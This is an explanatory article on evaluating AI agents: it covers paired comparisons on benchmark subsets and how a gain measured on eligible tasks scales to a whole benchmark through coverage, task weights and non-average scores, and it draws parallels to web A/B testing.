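# Scaling a Gain Measured on Some Tasks to a Whole Benchmark: Weights, Selection Bias and Reporting in Agent Evaluation

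## Benchmarks, paired runs and changes that touch only some tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading rule, and use the same benchmarks to test whether a change improves an agent. Many changes can affect only some of the tasks. For instance, a tool for reading PDF files doesn't help on a task without PDFs. So an evaluator may run the old and new agents only on tasks where the change could make a difference, measure the gain there, and calculate what it implies for the whole benchmark. The calculation takes one line, but it depends on assumptions about the tasks the evaluator didn't run.

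### What a benchmark score is

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a timed exam. In Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, each task consists of a written instruction, a software environment with the necessary files, a known correct solution, test code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor, memory and time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on issue reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). The ten public agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) have between 45 and 607 tasks.

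A pass usually counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. If every task has the same weight, an agent that solves 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%, and solving one more or one fewer task changes that score by 0.2 percentage points.

The score depends on the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it) and the limits. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running the same model, GPT 5.4. A test of one change therefore has to hold everything else fixed. The change is called the *treatment*, and the agent with the treatment and the baseline agent without it are the two *arms* of the comparison.

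### One run and the expected success rate

A *run* is one attempt by one arm at one task. Repeated runs may give different results, because language models normally choose each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical.

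Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that results still varied at temperature zero. Rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the tools and their timing can add further variation. Every later token depends on the text before it, so a small difference near the start can lead to a different strategy. In one example, two runs of the same model on a task from the web framework Django produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run began searching for a particular class and the other began checking the source code more generally. The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched a whole directory,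 found the right place and passed.

It follows that "the agent solved this task" and "the agent can solve this task" are different claims. The outcome of a run is a pass or a fail. The task's *expected success rate* for that agent is the share of passes over endlessly many repeats, and it may be 90% on one task and 50% on another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accordingly splits each observed score into an expected value and a random part that averages zero:

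$$s_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

On a task with a 90% success rate, a pass is 0.1 above the expected value $\mu_i$ and a fail is 0.9 below it. One run gives an unbiased but very rough estimate of $\mu_i$. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels much of the randomness, but single-run scores of an unchanged agent can still differ by several points.

Developers deciding whether to keep a treatment care about the expected rates, since they will use the agent many times. The quantity they want is the *full-benchmark effect*, the difference in expected score between the two arms over all tasks, with the benchmark's own weights. For 500 equally weighted tasks, with 1 for the treated arm and 0 for the baseline, it is

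$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{0,i}).$$

### Running both arms on the same tasks

If an evaluator gives the baseline and the treated agent different random sets of tasks, the treated agent might win because its tasks were easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who scored 50% and 60% on exams from different years. The higher scorer may have had the easier exam. The ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that one student is better if both had taken the same exam.

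Running both arms on the same tasks has this effect because the subtraction happens task by task. In the notation above, the difference on one task is

$$s_{1,i}-s_{0,i} = (\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{0,i}) + (\varepsilon_{1,i}-\varepsilon_{0,i}).$$

A task that both arms solve at the same rate, whether 10% or 90%, contributes zero on average to the estimated difference. Pairing therefore removes the effect of difficulty that the arms share, leaving the change in the success rate plus random variation from the two runs. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two models' scores have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 and no run-to-run variation. The reduction grows as the arms' scores become more correlated across tasks, and the scores of an agent and a lightly modified copy of it should be highly correlated.

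The average of these differences over the tasks that both arms ran is the *paired delta*. The following example will serve throughout. A benchmark has 500 equally weighted tasks, and the baseline agent solves 300 of them, or 60%. A developer adds a library of skills, which are written procedures that the agent can load when it needs them. The library can act on 100 of the tasks. On those 100, with one run per arm, the baseline solves 40 and the treated agent solves 55. Every task falls into one of four cells:

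| | Treated agent passes | Treated agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline passes** | 30 (solved by both) | 10 (regressions) | 40 |
| **Baseline fails** | 25 (gains) | 35 (failed by both) | 60 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A *gain* is a task that the baseline failed and the treated agent solved, and a *regression* is the reverse. If a benchmark of 100 tasks has 25 gains and 10 regressions, the other 65 tasks contribute nothing to the difference, so the paired delta is (25 − 10)/100, or +15 points.

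Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, filled in the same table for real skill libraries on two sets of office tasks. In one comparison, a library used with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 59 gains and 16 regressions on 392 spreadsheet tasks, a paired delta of +11.0 points. Across all eighteen comparisons, they counted 553 gains and 324 regressions, and every library broke at least one task. Counting regressions can also change which library looks best. On 94 questions about financial documents, three libraries gained 10, 11 and 12 tasks for the same agent but lost 2, 4 and 7, so the library with the fewest gains had the best net result.

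The ten regressions in the example may not all be tasks that the treatment harms, because regressions also occur by chance, as Zhang (2026) shows in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*. Suppose a treatment has no effect and each arm solves a task half the time. If the two runs are independent, the baseline passes and the treated agent fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the reverse is equally likely. A hundred such tasks would show about 25 gains and 25 regressions. The regression rate also depends on the *coupling*, meaning how the randomness of the two arms is linked. It would be zero if the arms always had the same luck and 50% if they always had opposite luck. The expected net difference, by contrast, is the same under any coupling that leaves each arm's own success rate unchanged. Tank and Nama ran each condition once per task, so their 324 regressions, like the ten in the example,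 are an unknown mixture of real harm and bad luck.

### Why evaluators run only some of the tasks

Much of agent engineering consists of changes that affect only some tasks. A restart rule, for example, has no effect on a run that never gets stuck. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) mapped 348 studies of replacing a single decision component, such as the part that picks tools, the monitor that issues warnings, or the rule for when to stop or restart.

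The obvious reason to leave out the remaining tasks is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and that a single pass over 50 SWE-bench tasks has cost up to $1,600. For more recent models, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives agent costs of about $120 for GPT-6-sol and $354 for Opus 5.5 for one attempt at each of 75 tasks. The Opus 5.5 cost works out to $4.72 a run. At that price, one run per arm would cost $4,720 on all 500 tasks of the example and $944 on the 100 tasks alone. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has five attempts per task, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). With five runs per task in each arm, the full comparison would take 5,000 runs and cost $23,600. The $4,720 needed to run all 500 tasks once per arm would also pay for five runs per arm on each of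 the 100 relevant tasks.

The other reason to leave out the 400 tasks that the skill library cannot act on is noise, which would remain even if runs were free. In the example, the baseline solved 260 of these tasks. Suppose that it always solves 210, never solves 90, and solves the last 100 half the time. If both arms are run independently, those last 100 will again show about 25 gains and 25 regressions, none caused by the library. The gains and regressions cancel on average, but in any one comparison they will typically differ by about seven tasks. The real net gain on the 100 tasks that the library can act on was only 15. Leaving out the 400 removes this noise without losing any of the library's effect, provided the library truly cannot affect them.

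Some evaluators narrow the task set for a different purpose. *SkillCenter* (2026), a study of a large skill library, draws on roughly 2,000 tasks in 51 domains but restricts its general analysis to domains where the baseline agent solved at least one task, so that the comparison can show a difference. This selects domains by baseline performance rather than by where the skills could apply, and it needs a separate defence.

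Web companies met the same problem when they tested features that few users see. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its site to a random part of its users and the old version to the rest. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the example of a better weather result in a search engine, which can matter only to people who search for the weather. Some features at Microsoft came up in less than 0.1% of traffic. Users whom a feature cannot reach add noise and dilute its measured effect, so the usual remedy is to compare only the users it could have reached and then convert the result to an effect over all users. Without that conversion, teams whose features differ in reach would be hard to compare, because a large change is much easier to achieve in a small group. More recently, the furniture retailer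 Wayfair tested AI-written summaries of customer reviews, which only about 34% of the customers in the test scrolled far enough to see. In *When Assigned Isn't Exposed*, Wayfair reports that the rate of adding products to the cart changed by −0.01% over all customers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and rose by 0.20% among those who saw the summaries. Agent evaluators have an advantage over web companies because both arms can attempt the same task, whereas a shopper gets only one version of the page.

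The developer in the example now has a paired delta of +15 points on 100 tasks and no treated runs on the other 400. Reporting a 15-point improvement on the whole benchmark would be wrong unless the library somehow helped the other 400 tasks just as much. If the library changes nothing on those tasks, a net gain of 15 tasks out of 500 is +3 points, a rise from 60% to 63%. Without some reason to believe this assumption, the full-benchmark effect is unknown, because a net loss of 15 tasks among the 400, fewer than 4% of them, would cancel the gain.

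## When a change can affect a task and when it cannot

The +3 points in the example depend on how the developer sorted the 500 tasks. A task is *eligible* if the treatment could change its outcome. The developer judges this from facts fixed before any run: the instruction, the starting files, the available tools, the limits, the model and harness, and the treatment itself. The developer excludes the other tasks and assumes the effect on them is zero. Two people who apply the same eligibility rule should get the same list of tasks before either arm has run.

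Whether a task is eligible is separate from whether the agent sees the treatment, uses it, or gets a different outcome. Many harnesses list every installed skill in the prompt on every task, so the library in the example could be visible on all 500 tasks, although only 100 are eligible. The agent might open a skill on 70 of those 100 in one pass and on a slightly different 70 in the next. The outcome changed on 35 of the 100, partly by chance. An eligible task stays eligible even if the agent ignores the library or both arms pass. Re-sorting the tasks by what the agent did would also introduce bias.

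### From exposure to outcome

In his review of tool and skill evaluations, Zhang separates five levels at which an evaluator can observe a treatment:

| Level | What happens | With a skill library |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | The agent can see or call a candidate | Skill names and descriptions are in the prompt |
| **Retrieval** | A search ranks candidates for the current request | The search returns the closest matches |
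| **Activation** | A candidate enters the context or runs | The full text of a skill loads |
| **Use** | The agent follows the content | The agent carries out the procedure |
| **Outcome** | The run ends with a result and a cost | The tests pass or fail |

A run can stop at any of these levels. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave language models a search tool that added the full text of up to three matching skills to the context. On 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 received at least one skill every time, but only 18.8% of its answers contained a skill's name or a recognisable piece of its code, and 11.2% did so and were correct. The text match is a rough proxy, since a model can follow advice without copying it. The "usage rate" is either 100% or about 19%, depending on whether an evaluator counts receiving a skill or showing a text match in the answer. Zhang therefore asks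 evaluators to state exactly which event they count, and to distinguish a search that returns nothing from one that returns a skill.

The agent may go through the levels again at every step, and each action changes the situation in which it makes the next choice. Exposure can also affect the outcome directly, because the model reads the descriptions whether or not it opens a skill. A task may therefore turn out differently even if the agent never gets past exposure.

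### The zero-effect assumption

Write $E$ for the set of eligible tasks. The *zero-effect assumption* is that the treatment leaves the expected success rate unchanged on all the others:

$$\mu_{1,i}=\mu_{0,i}\quad\text{for every task } i\notin E.$$

Individual runs may still differ by luck. The total would also be correct if harms and benefits on the excluded tasks cancelled exactly, but there is seldom reason to expect that. Deng and Hu state the same assumption for websites, where analyzing only the visits in which a feature appeared assumes that the feature had no effect on the other visits.

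The assumption that a change has no effect on the excluded tasks is sometimes true by construction. Suppose a harness mentions its PDF tool only when the workspace contains a PDF, and the agent cannot obtain a PDF any other way. On every other task, the two arms have the same prompt, tools and budget, so they are the same program. The assumption can fail when some part of the treatment also reaches the excluded tasks.

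Skill descriptions are the best-documented case. Tank and Nama ran 486 office tasks on three combinations of model and harness, under four conditions (no skills and three different libraries), once each, for a total of 5,832 runs. The descriptions stayed in the prompt throughout, but the body of a skill loaded only if the agent opened it. One question asked for a moving average of a customs-duty rate. Without skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.708% and passed. With each of the three libraries, it opened no skill, answered 38.757% and failed. Tank and Nama connect the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the descriptions. They attribute 14 of the 81 regressions on document questions, and 70 of the 243 on spreadsheets, to descriptions alone. Gains occurred in the same way. MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill on only 5 to 14% of spreadsheet tasks, and of the 62 gains that one library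 produced, 52 came when the model had opened no skill.

Many of these changes could again be luck. GPT-5.4-mini read a skill file on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks and had 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 regressions per library, which is close to what two identical agents might show. Tank and Nama accepted a task changing in the same direction under several libraries as one sign of influence, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because all three comparisons share a single baseline run. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time under every condition and the baseline happens to pass, all three treated runs will fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and three harmless libraries will appear to have broken the same task. The descriptions probably do change some outcomes, but we can't tell how many from these data.

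In a cleaner case from Cho and Park, the two arms had the same prompt, except that one included the definition of the search tool. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, never received a skill, yet its accuracy fell by 65.8 points, so skill text cannot have caused the drop. Four other models received a skill on eight problems or fewer, and their accuracy changed by between −5.0 and +1.7 points. The same few lines of tool definition can reduce accuracy far more in one model than in another, so an eligibility list drawn up for one model may be wrong for the next.

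A library also makes the context longer. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents with and without human-written skills, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The two groups contain different tasks, so the extra text may not explain the smaller gain. Zhang describes an experiment by Song and Wei that held the tasks fixed. For 38 task-model pairs in which the skills helped, they enlarged the library to 202 skills, and the pass rate fell by 21 points. They attributed 14 points of the loss to the agent choosing different skills and 7 to the longer context. The interval for the 7-point loss runs from a 13-point gain to a 25-point loss, so the effect of length alone remains unclear.

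A step budget can let the treatment change the result on an excluded task. Suppose an agent may make eight model calls and the treatment uses one to check whether any skill applies. On an excluded task the check correctly finds none, but the agent has only seven calls left, so it will fail a task that needs eight. Zhao and Li (2026), in *To Optimize or Not to Optimize*, use this kind of accounting in AgentInputLab, a toolkit for testing methods that rewrite a request, plan, fetch evidence or ask a question before the agent acts. The standard budget is eight calls and 4,096 output tokens, and whatever the method uses is deducted from the agent's budget. With GPT-OSS-20B, one method that rewrites requests before retrieval scored 3.0 on a set of workflow tasks under the tightest budget and 33.3 under the loosest. Zhang counts such overhead as part of the treatment, and a developer who will ship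 the treatment with its overhead has to count the resulting failures too.

Memory can carry an effect from one task to another when an agent keeps notes or writes new skills as it works through a sequence. If the agent writes a note on task 7, which is eligible, and reads it on task 8, which is not, the treatment has reached task 8, though the evaluator could not tell this from task 8 alone. The success rate on task 8 then depends on which tasks came before. Running only the 100 eligible tasks also changes what is in memory when the agent reaches each of them, so even their paired delta may differ from the one they would have in a full pass. Deng and Hu handle lasting effects on websites by keeping all of a user's visits from the first encounter with the feature onwards. An agent evaluator can likewise treat every task after the first eligible one as eligible, or clear the memory before each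 task.

### Ways of deciding eligibility

The easiest rule to apply uses only the task text, for example by searching it for words that also occur in the skill descriptions. It misses any need that appears only when the agent opens the files, for example when the task is "summarise the attachments" and the attachments are PDFs. It also includes tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't need it. In *SkillCenter*, skills picked by keyword matching never did better than a placebo, and even the skill a task needed was decisive only when the model lacked the knowledge in it.

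A rule based on required files or tools is easier to check. "The workspace contains a PDF" identifies tasks with an attached PDF but misses those where the agent downloads one partway through. A general debugging procedure may have no characteristic file. The tools in a task's reference solution are also an uncertain guide, because an agent may solve the task another way. Zhang notes this problem in ToolRet, a tool-retrieval benchmark, where tools outside the labelled set may also solve a request.

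AgentInputLab checks the starting state (the request, the history, the visible context, the tools, the permitted knowledge sources and the remaining budget) and admits a method only if the state meets that method's requirements. For example, a method that asks the user a question needs a way to ask. The toolkit then restores the same checkpoint separately for each arm. Eligibility shows only that a method can run, not that it helps. In 5,070 comparisons on eligible tasks, Zhao and Li found that the score rose in 11.0%, fell in 6.1% and stayed the same in 82.9%.

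They also labelled each input by whether it showed the need the method was meant to address. For a method that asks clarifying questions, the gain with Qwen3-4B was 14.5 points larger on inputs with that need. But SkillOpt, which supplies the agent with skill text, gained 0.4 points on the inputs that seemed to call for it and 4.7 on the rest. A developer who used those labels to decide which inputs SkillOpt could affect would have missed most of its gain by assuming that the gain on the rest was zero.

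Human labels share this weakness. Experts wrote the skills in *SkillsBench* alongside the tasks. *SkillFlow* (2025) uses these pairings to test skill search, and notes that a paired skill is relevant to the task's topic but isn't guaranteed to help. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that opening the labelled skill was neither sufficient nor necessary for success, and that related skills could also help. In 65.7% of the skill cases examined, the skill mainly gave the agent a steadier procedure for things like setup and checking, while in 4.5% it mainly supplied missing facts. A person who labels tasks by subject will tend to overlook procedural help.

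A change can affect a task's score by an even less obvious route. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) audited a task about protein expression that requires spreadsheet formulas. The grader reads only the values stored in the file, and a workbook written by a program may have none until it is recalculated. The spreadsheet skill instructs the agent to recalculate before saving. Scores were 9.3% without the skills and 79.6% with them. A labeller would have had to read the grading code to see in advance how large the effect might be.

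If it is unclear whether the treatment can affect a task, the task should be included. Including a task that the treatment can't affect requires extra runs and adds noise, but the estimate is still right on average. Leaving out a task that the treatment does affect biases the total, and more repeats on the eligible tasks won't remove that bias.

### The parallel with the exclusion restriction

Statisticians make a similar assumption when they analyse trials in which some people decline the treatment. Suppose a trial offers a training course to people chosen at random, and only some of them attend. To estimate how the course changed the earnings of those who attended because of the offer, an analyst assumes that the offer affected earnings only through attendance. The offer is called an instrumental variable, and the assumption is the *exclusion restriction*. For an agent, installing the library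 is like the offer, and opening a skill is like attending. A description that changes an answer when no skill is open breaks the restriction, just as an offer letter would if it prompted people to look for better jobs.

Zhang calls the analogy partial. The standard analysis treats "would attend if offered" as a fixed trait of a person, but an agent may open a skill on a task in one run and ignore it in the next. The assumptions also differ. The zero-effect assumption concerns only the excluded tasks. On eligible tasks, the library may affect results through its descriptions, its bodies or the steps it uses up, and all of these count toward the effect of installing it. The developer needs the exclusion restriction to credit the gain to the opened skills. In Zhang's example, the descriptions improve every task and the bodies are useless, so installing the library helps in runs where the agent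 opens a skill, even though opening it has no effect.

The trial's analyst can't observe the same person with and without the offer, but an agent developer can run any excluded task with and without the change and compare the results.

### Testing the assumption

Comparing the two arms' complete prompts, tool lists and limits on the excluded tasks is a useful first check that requires no runs. It can also reveal errors in the baseline. In the *SkillsBench* records that Zhang and Long examined, four of six supposedly skill-free runs in the OpenHands harness listed 48 built-in skills.

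If anything differs, the developer should draw a random sample of the excluded tasks and run both arms on it. A hand-picked sample would tend to contain the most obviously irrelevant tasks, where a violation is least likely. Deng and Hu recommend an equivalent check for websites, called trigger-complement analysis, which looks for an effect in the visits left out of the main comparison.

A non-significant result from such a sample doesn't show that the effect is zero. Suppose that the developer samples 50 of the 400 excluded tasks and runs each arm once. As in the earlier illustration, a quarter of the tasks are coin flips and the rest always end the same way. The difference between two independent coin flips has a variance of 0.5, so the average over all the tasks is 0.125, and the standard error of the paired delta is

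$$\sqrt{0.125/50}=0.05.$$

The 95% interval is then about ±10 points, or ±40 tasks out of 400, while the library's net gain on the eligible tasks was 15 tasks. Running all 400 tasks once per arm would narrow the interval to about ±3.5 points, or ±14 tasks.

Zhang and Long show the same thing with real data. They tested 83 tasks and found significant gains on 30 and a significant loss on none. But with at most three runs per condition, they could detect a loss on a single task only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points. They then selected the combinations of agent and task in which skills seemed to hurt, and scored them on runs held back from the selection. The average change was still −6.9 points, with an interval from −12.9 to −0.7. So some of the losses were real, although no single task had shown a significant one. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect on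 the excluded tasks is tolerable, and check whether the whole interval lies inside that margin.

If the sample shows an effect, another arm can help locate its source. Tank and Nama recommend comparing no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies. The difference between the first two is the effect of the descriptions, and the difference between the last two is what the bodies add. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) made the second comparison on medical tasks. Accuracy was 91.95% with the full skills and 50.57% when the agent could see only the descriptions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) instead compares no skill, skills chosen by a person, and a library that the agent searches itself. These conditions separate the value of the content from the difficulty of finding it, but they don't measure the effect of the descriptions. A descriptions-only arm needs care because the agent may waste steps trying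 to open missing bodies.

If the descriptions turn out to matter, every task on which they appear is eligible, and the developer should run the whole benchmark. Alternatively, the developer can use the descriptions-only agent as the baseline. Both arms then have the same prompt on the excluded tasks, and a zero effect is plausible wherever the agent opens no skill. But the result would measure what the skill bodies add to an agent that already has the descriptions, not the effect of installing the library.

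## The scaling formula and the weights behind it

If the developer has good grounds for assuming zero effect on the 400 excluded tasks, a 15-point gain on the other 100 tasks is multiplied by 0.2 to give a 3-point gain on the whole benchmark. The multiplier is 0.2 only because all 500 tasks have the same weight. With other weights, the same net gain of 15 tasks could raise the benchmark score by less than one point or by as much as six.

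### Splitting the full effect

Let $w_i$ be the weight of task $i$ in the benchmark score, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $\delta_i=\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{0,i}$ be the treatment's effect on the expected success rate of that task. The full-benchmark effect is the weighted sum of these effects, which splits into a part from the eligible tasks $E$ and a part from the rest:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\in E}w_i\delta_i+\sum_{i\notin E}w_i\delta_i.$$

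*Coverage*, written $c$, is the total weight of the eligible tasks. Dividing the sum over eligible tasks by $c$ gives their weighted average effect, $\Delta_E$. Dividing the sum over the other tasks by their total weight, $1-c$, gives $\Delta_R$. Therefore

$$\Delta=c\,\Delta_E+(1-c)\,\Delta_R.$$

This identity holds for any treatment and any division of the tasks because it only regroups a sum. The zero-effect assumption sets $\Delta_R$ to zero, which reduces the identity to the scaling formula, $\Delta=c\,\Delta_E$. Replacing $\Delta_E$ with the measured paired delta gives the *scaled estimate*.

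In the example, $c=100/500=0.2$, so the scaled estimate is 0.2 × 15 = +3.0 points, and the expected score rises from 60% to 63%. Adding the full 15 points to the 60% would wrongly give 75%.

The identity can also be used to calculate the error from wrongly assuming zero effect on the excluded tasks. With 20% coverage, each point of effect on the excluded tasks changes the total by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for each point on the eligible tasks. If the skill descriptions lower the success rate on the excluded tasks by one point, the true full-benchmark effect is +2.2 instead of +3.0. This imbalance grows as coverage falls. With 5% coverage and the same +15, the scaled estimate is +0.75, and a loss of 0.8 points on the remaining tasks would cancel it. Treatments that affect very few tasks therefore depend most on the zero-effect assumption, even though they also benefit most from a subset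 comparison.

Web companies know the scaling formula as dilution. In Deng and Hu's version, the effect over all users equals the effect among users who encountered the feature, times the share of users who encountered it:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\Delta_{\text{Tr}}\times\frac{N_{\text{Tr}}}{N}.$$

They prove it for metrics that add up over a user's visits, such as the number of queries. The term that the formula drops can be large on websites too. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) warn that a new feature often gets its clicks by taking them from other parts of the page.

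Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide to analysing A/B tests, sets two conditions for diluting a result: a statistically significant effect among the users who encountered the feature, and no detected effect among the others. The scaling formula needs the effect on the others to be zero, which the second condition doesn't guarantee because a test can easily miss a small effect. The formula doesn't need the first condition either, and requiring significance makes the estimates that pass too large on average, because lucky results are more likely to pass.

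### Coverage is a share of weight

The share of tasks equals coverage only when all tasks count equally. Many benchmarks sort their tasks into groups, score each group, and average the group scores. Evaluators call this a macro average, and an average over all tasks a micro average. Suppose the 500 tasks come from ten code repositories, and the benchmark score is the plain average of the ten repository scores. Each repository then has a weight of 10%, split equally among its tasks. A task has a weight of 0.05% in a repository with 200 tasks and 0.4% in a repository with 25.

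| Benchmark score and place of the 100 eligible tasks | Weight per eligible task | Coverage | Scaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 500 tasks | 0.2% | 20% | +3.0 points |
| Average over ten repositories; eligible tasks are half of one 200-task repository | 0.05% | 5% | +0.75 points |
| Average over ten repositories; eligible tasks are four whole repositories of 25 tasks | 0.4% | 40% | +6.0 points |

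Each row has the same runs, the same number of tasks and the same net gain of 15 tasks, but the largest estimate is eight times the smallest. A developer who always multiplied by 0.2 would get four times the correct estimate in the second row and half the correct estimate in the third.

The paired delta must also use the benchmark's weights. Suppose the four repositories have 40, 20, 20 and 20 eligible tasks instead of 25 each, and the library gains a net 12 tasks in the largest and one in each of the others. The net gain is still 15 tasks out of 100, or 15 points, but the repository deltas are +30, +5, +5 and +5 points, which average 11.25. The effect on the benchmark is 0.4 × 11.25 = +4.5 points. Multiplying the correct coverage of 0.4 by the unweighted delta of 15 points would give +6.0, which overstates the effect by a third.

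Published benchmarks weight tasks differently enough to affect the calculation. *SkillBuffBench* uses the unweighted mean over tasks, so coverage can be calculated by counting tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on work from companies, averages six occupational domains equally. Its human resources domain has 11 tasks and its procurement and operations domain has 23, so one human resources task contributes up to 1.5 points to the overall score and one procurement task up to 0.7. A treatment that can act on every task in just one of these domains has a coverage of one sixth, whichever domain it is, even though procurement has about twice as many tasks.

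The contrast is greater in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for models that take images. Its smallest ability groups have 10 items, and its character recognition group has 484. One more solved item raises the score of a 10-item group by 10 points and the character recognition score by about 0.21. In an equal average over the 21 abilities, five more solved items would add 2.4 points to the total if they were in a 10-item group and 0.05 points if they were in character recognition. GPT-5.6-Sol's overall score is 37.2 with items weighted equally, 36.5 with abilities weighted equally, and 35.1 with seven categories weighted equally. A model's total can therefore be almost the same under several weightings even when the effect of a narrow change differs about fiftyfold between ability groups.

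Reweighting tends to change the size of the gaps between models more often than their order. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) re-scored 15 language models on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, under three sets of weights. The best model led the runner-up by 9.8 points with equal weight on each subject, by 10.7 with weights proportional to the number of questions, and by 10.5 with double weight on 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The ranking didn't change. Rankings can change when a few tasks carry a lot of weight. *NFTBench* (2026), which has agents carry out tasks involving digital tokens, compared its headline score with two alternatives. One of them gives equal weight to six groups of tasks, one of which has only three tasks, so each of those three is worth 5.6 points. Haiku 5.5 dropped from fourth place to sixth under that weighting, while the top three kept their places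 under all three scores. The choice of weights may be harmless for someone who only needs to know which of two agents is better, but it always matters for a scaled estimate, because the estimate is a size.

### Scores that are not averages over tasks

The identity requires a score that is an average over tasks with fixed weights. Most benchmark scores meet this requirement, including those that count a task as solved only if the agent passes all four of four attempts, or if it passes at least one. Scaling works for these scores if the developer measures the delta with the same rule as the benchmark. Deltas from different rules are not interchangeable. If a treatment raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 80%, the gain is 30 points for a single attempt, 35 points for passing all four and 6 points for passing at least one.

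SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents make real software run faster, uses a harmonic mean. It gives each of 498 tasks a speed ratio, and the score is one divided by the average of the ratios' reciprocals. Reciprocals of small numbers are large, so the worst tasks dominate that average. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the worst 10 tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score's denominator, depending on the submission.

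Four tasks with ratios 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 4/(1+1+1+10), or 0.31. Doubling one of the 1s raises it to 0.32. Doubling the 0.1 raises it to 0.50, although the ratio on that task rose by only 0.1. No fixed coverage could describe both changes, because a task's influence depends on how well the agent does on it and on all the others. The average of the reciprocals is an ordinary average, so the developer can apply the identity to that and then invert the result. Unlike the scaling formula for an ordinary average, the inversion also needs baseline results for the excluded tasks.

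### Relative gains do not scale by coverage

Developers often state a gain as a percentage of the baseline. On the eligible tasks, the baseline solved 40 and the treated agent 55, a relative gain of 15/40, or 37.5%. On the whole benchmark, the expected number of solved tasks rises from 300 to 315, a relative gain of 5%. Multiplying the 37.5% by coverage overstates this gain, giving 0.2 × 37.5% = 7.5%.

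Dividing both sides of the scaling formula by the baseline's full score $\mu_0$ shows where the error comes from. With $\mu_{0,E}$ for the baseline's score on the eligible tasks,

$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu_0}=\frac{c\,\mu_{0,E}}{\mu_0}\times\frac{\Delta_E}{\mu_{0,E}}.$$

The correct multiplier is the share of the baseline's score that comes from the eligible tasks. In the example, 40 of the 300 tasks the baseline solves are eligible, so the share is 13.3%, and a 37.5% gain on the eligible tasks becomes a 5% gain on the whole benchmark. This share equals coverage only if the baseline has the same solve rate on the eligible tasks as on the whole benchmark. Here it solves 40% of the eligible tasks and 60% overall, so multiplying by coverage overstates the gain by half.

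Kohavi and colleagues point out the same problem for websites. They write that a 10% improvement for 1% of users has an overall impact of "approximately" 0.1%, because the true figure will differ if those users' metrics differ from the average. For counts such as sessions per user, Microsoft also approximates the overall change by multiplying the relative change among users who encountered the feature by their share of all users. Neither source indicates how large the error can be.

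Multiplying a relative gain by coverage can give a result that is off by a factor of ten, even in an ordinary case. In *A/B Testing Triggers*, Kuan-Hao (Wilson) describes a shop that changes its checkout page. Of 100,000 visitors in each arm, 10,000 reach the checkout, so coverage is 10%. Purchases rise from 5,000 to 5,250. The purchase rate rises from 50% to 52.5% among visitors who reach the checkout, and from 5% to 5.25% among all visitors. The absolute gain therefore shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.25, which equals 2.5 multiplied by coverage. The relative gain is 5% in both groups because every purchase comes from someone who reached the checkout, so multiplying it by coverage would incorrectly give 0.5%.

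For agents, the error will more often go the other way and overstate the gain, because developers tend to build tools and skills for tasks the agent is bad at. Suppose the baseline had solved one of the 100 eligible tasks and the treated agent 16, with the baseline still solving 300 tasks across the whole benchmark. The relative gain on the subset is 1,500%, and a fifth of that is 300%, which would mean the treated agent solved 240% of the benchmark's tasks. The actual relative gain is 5%, as before. If the baseline solved none of the eligible tasks, the relative gain would be undefined, but the absolute delta could still be scaled.

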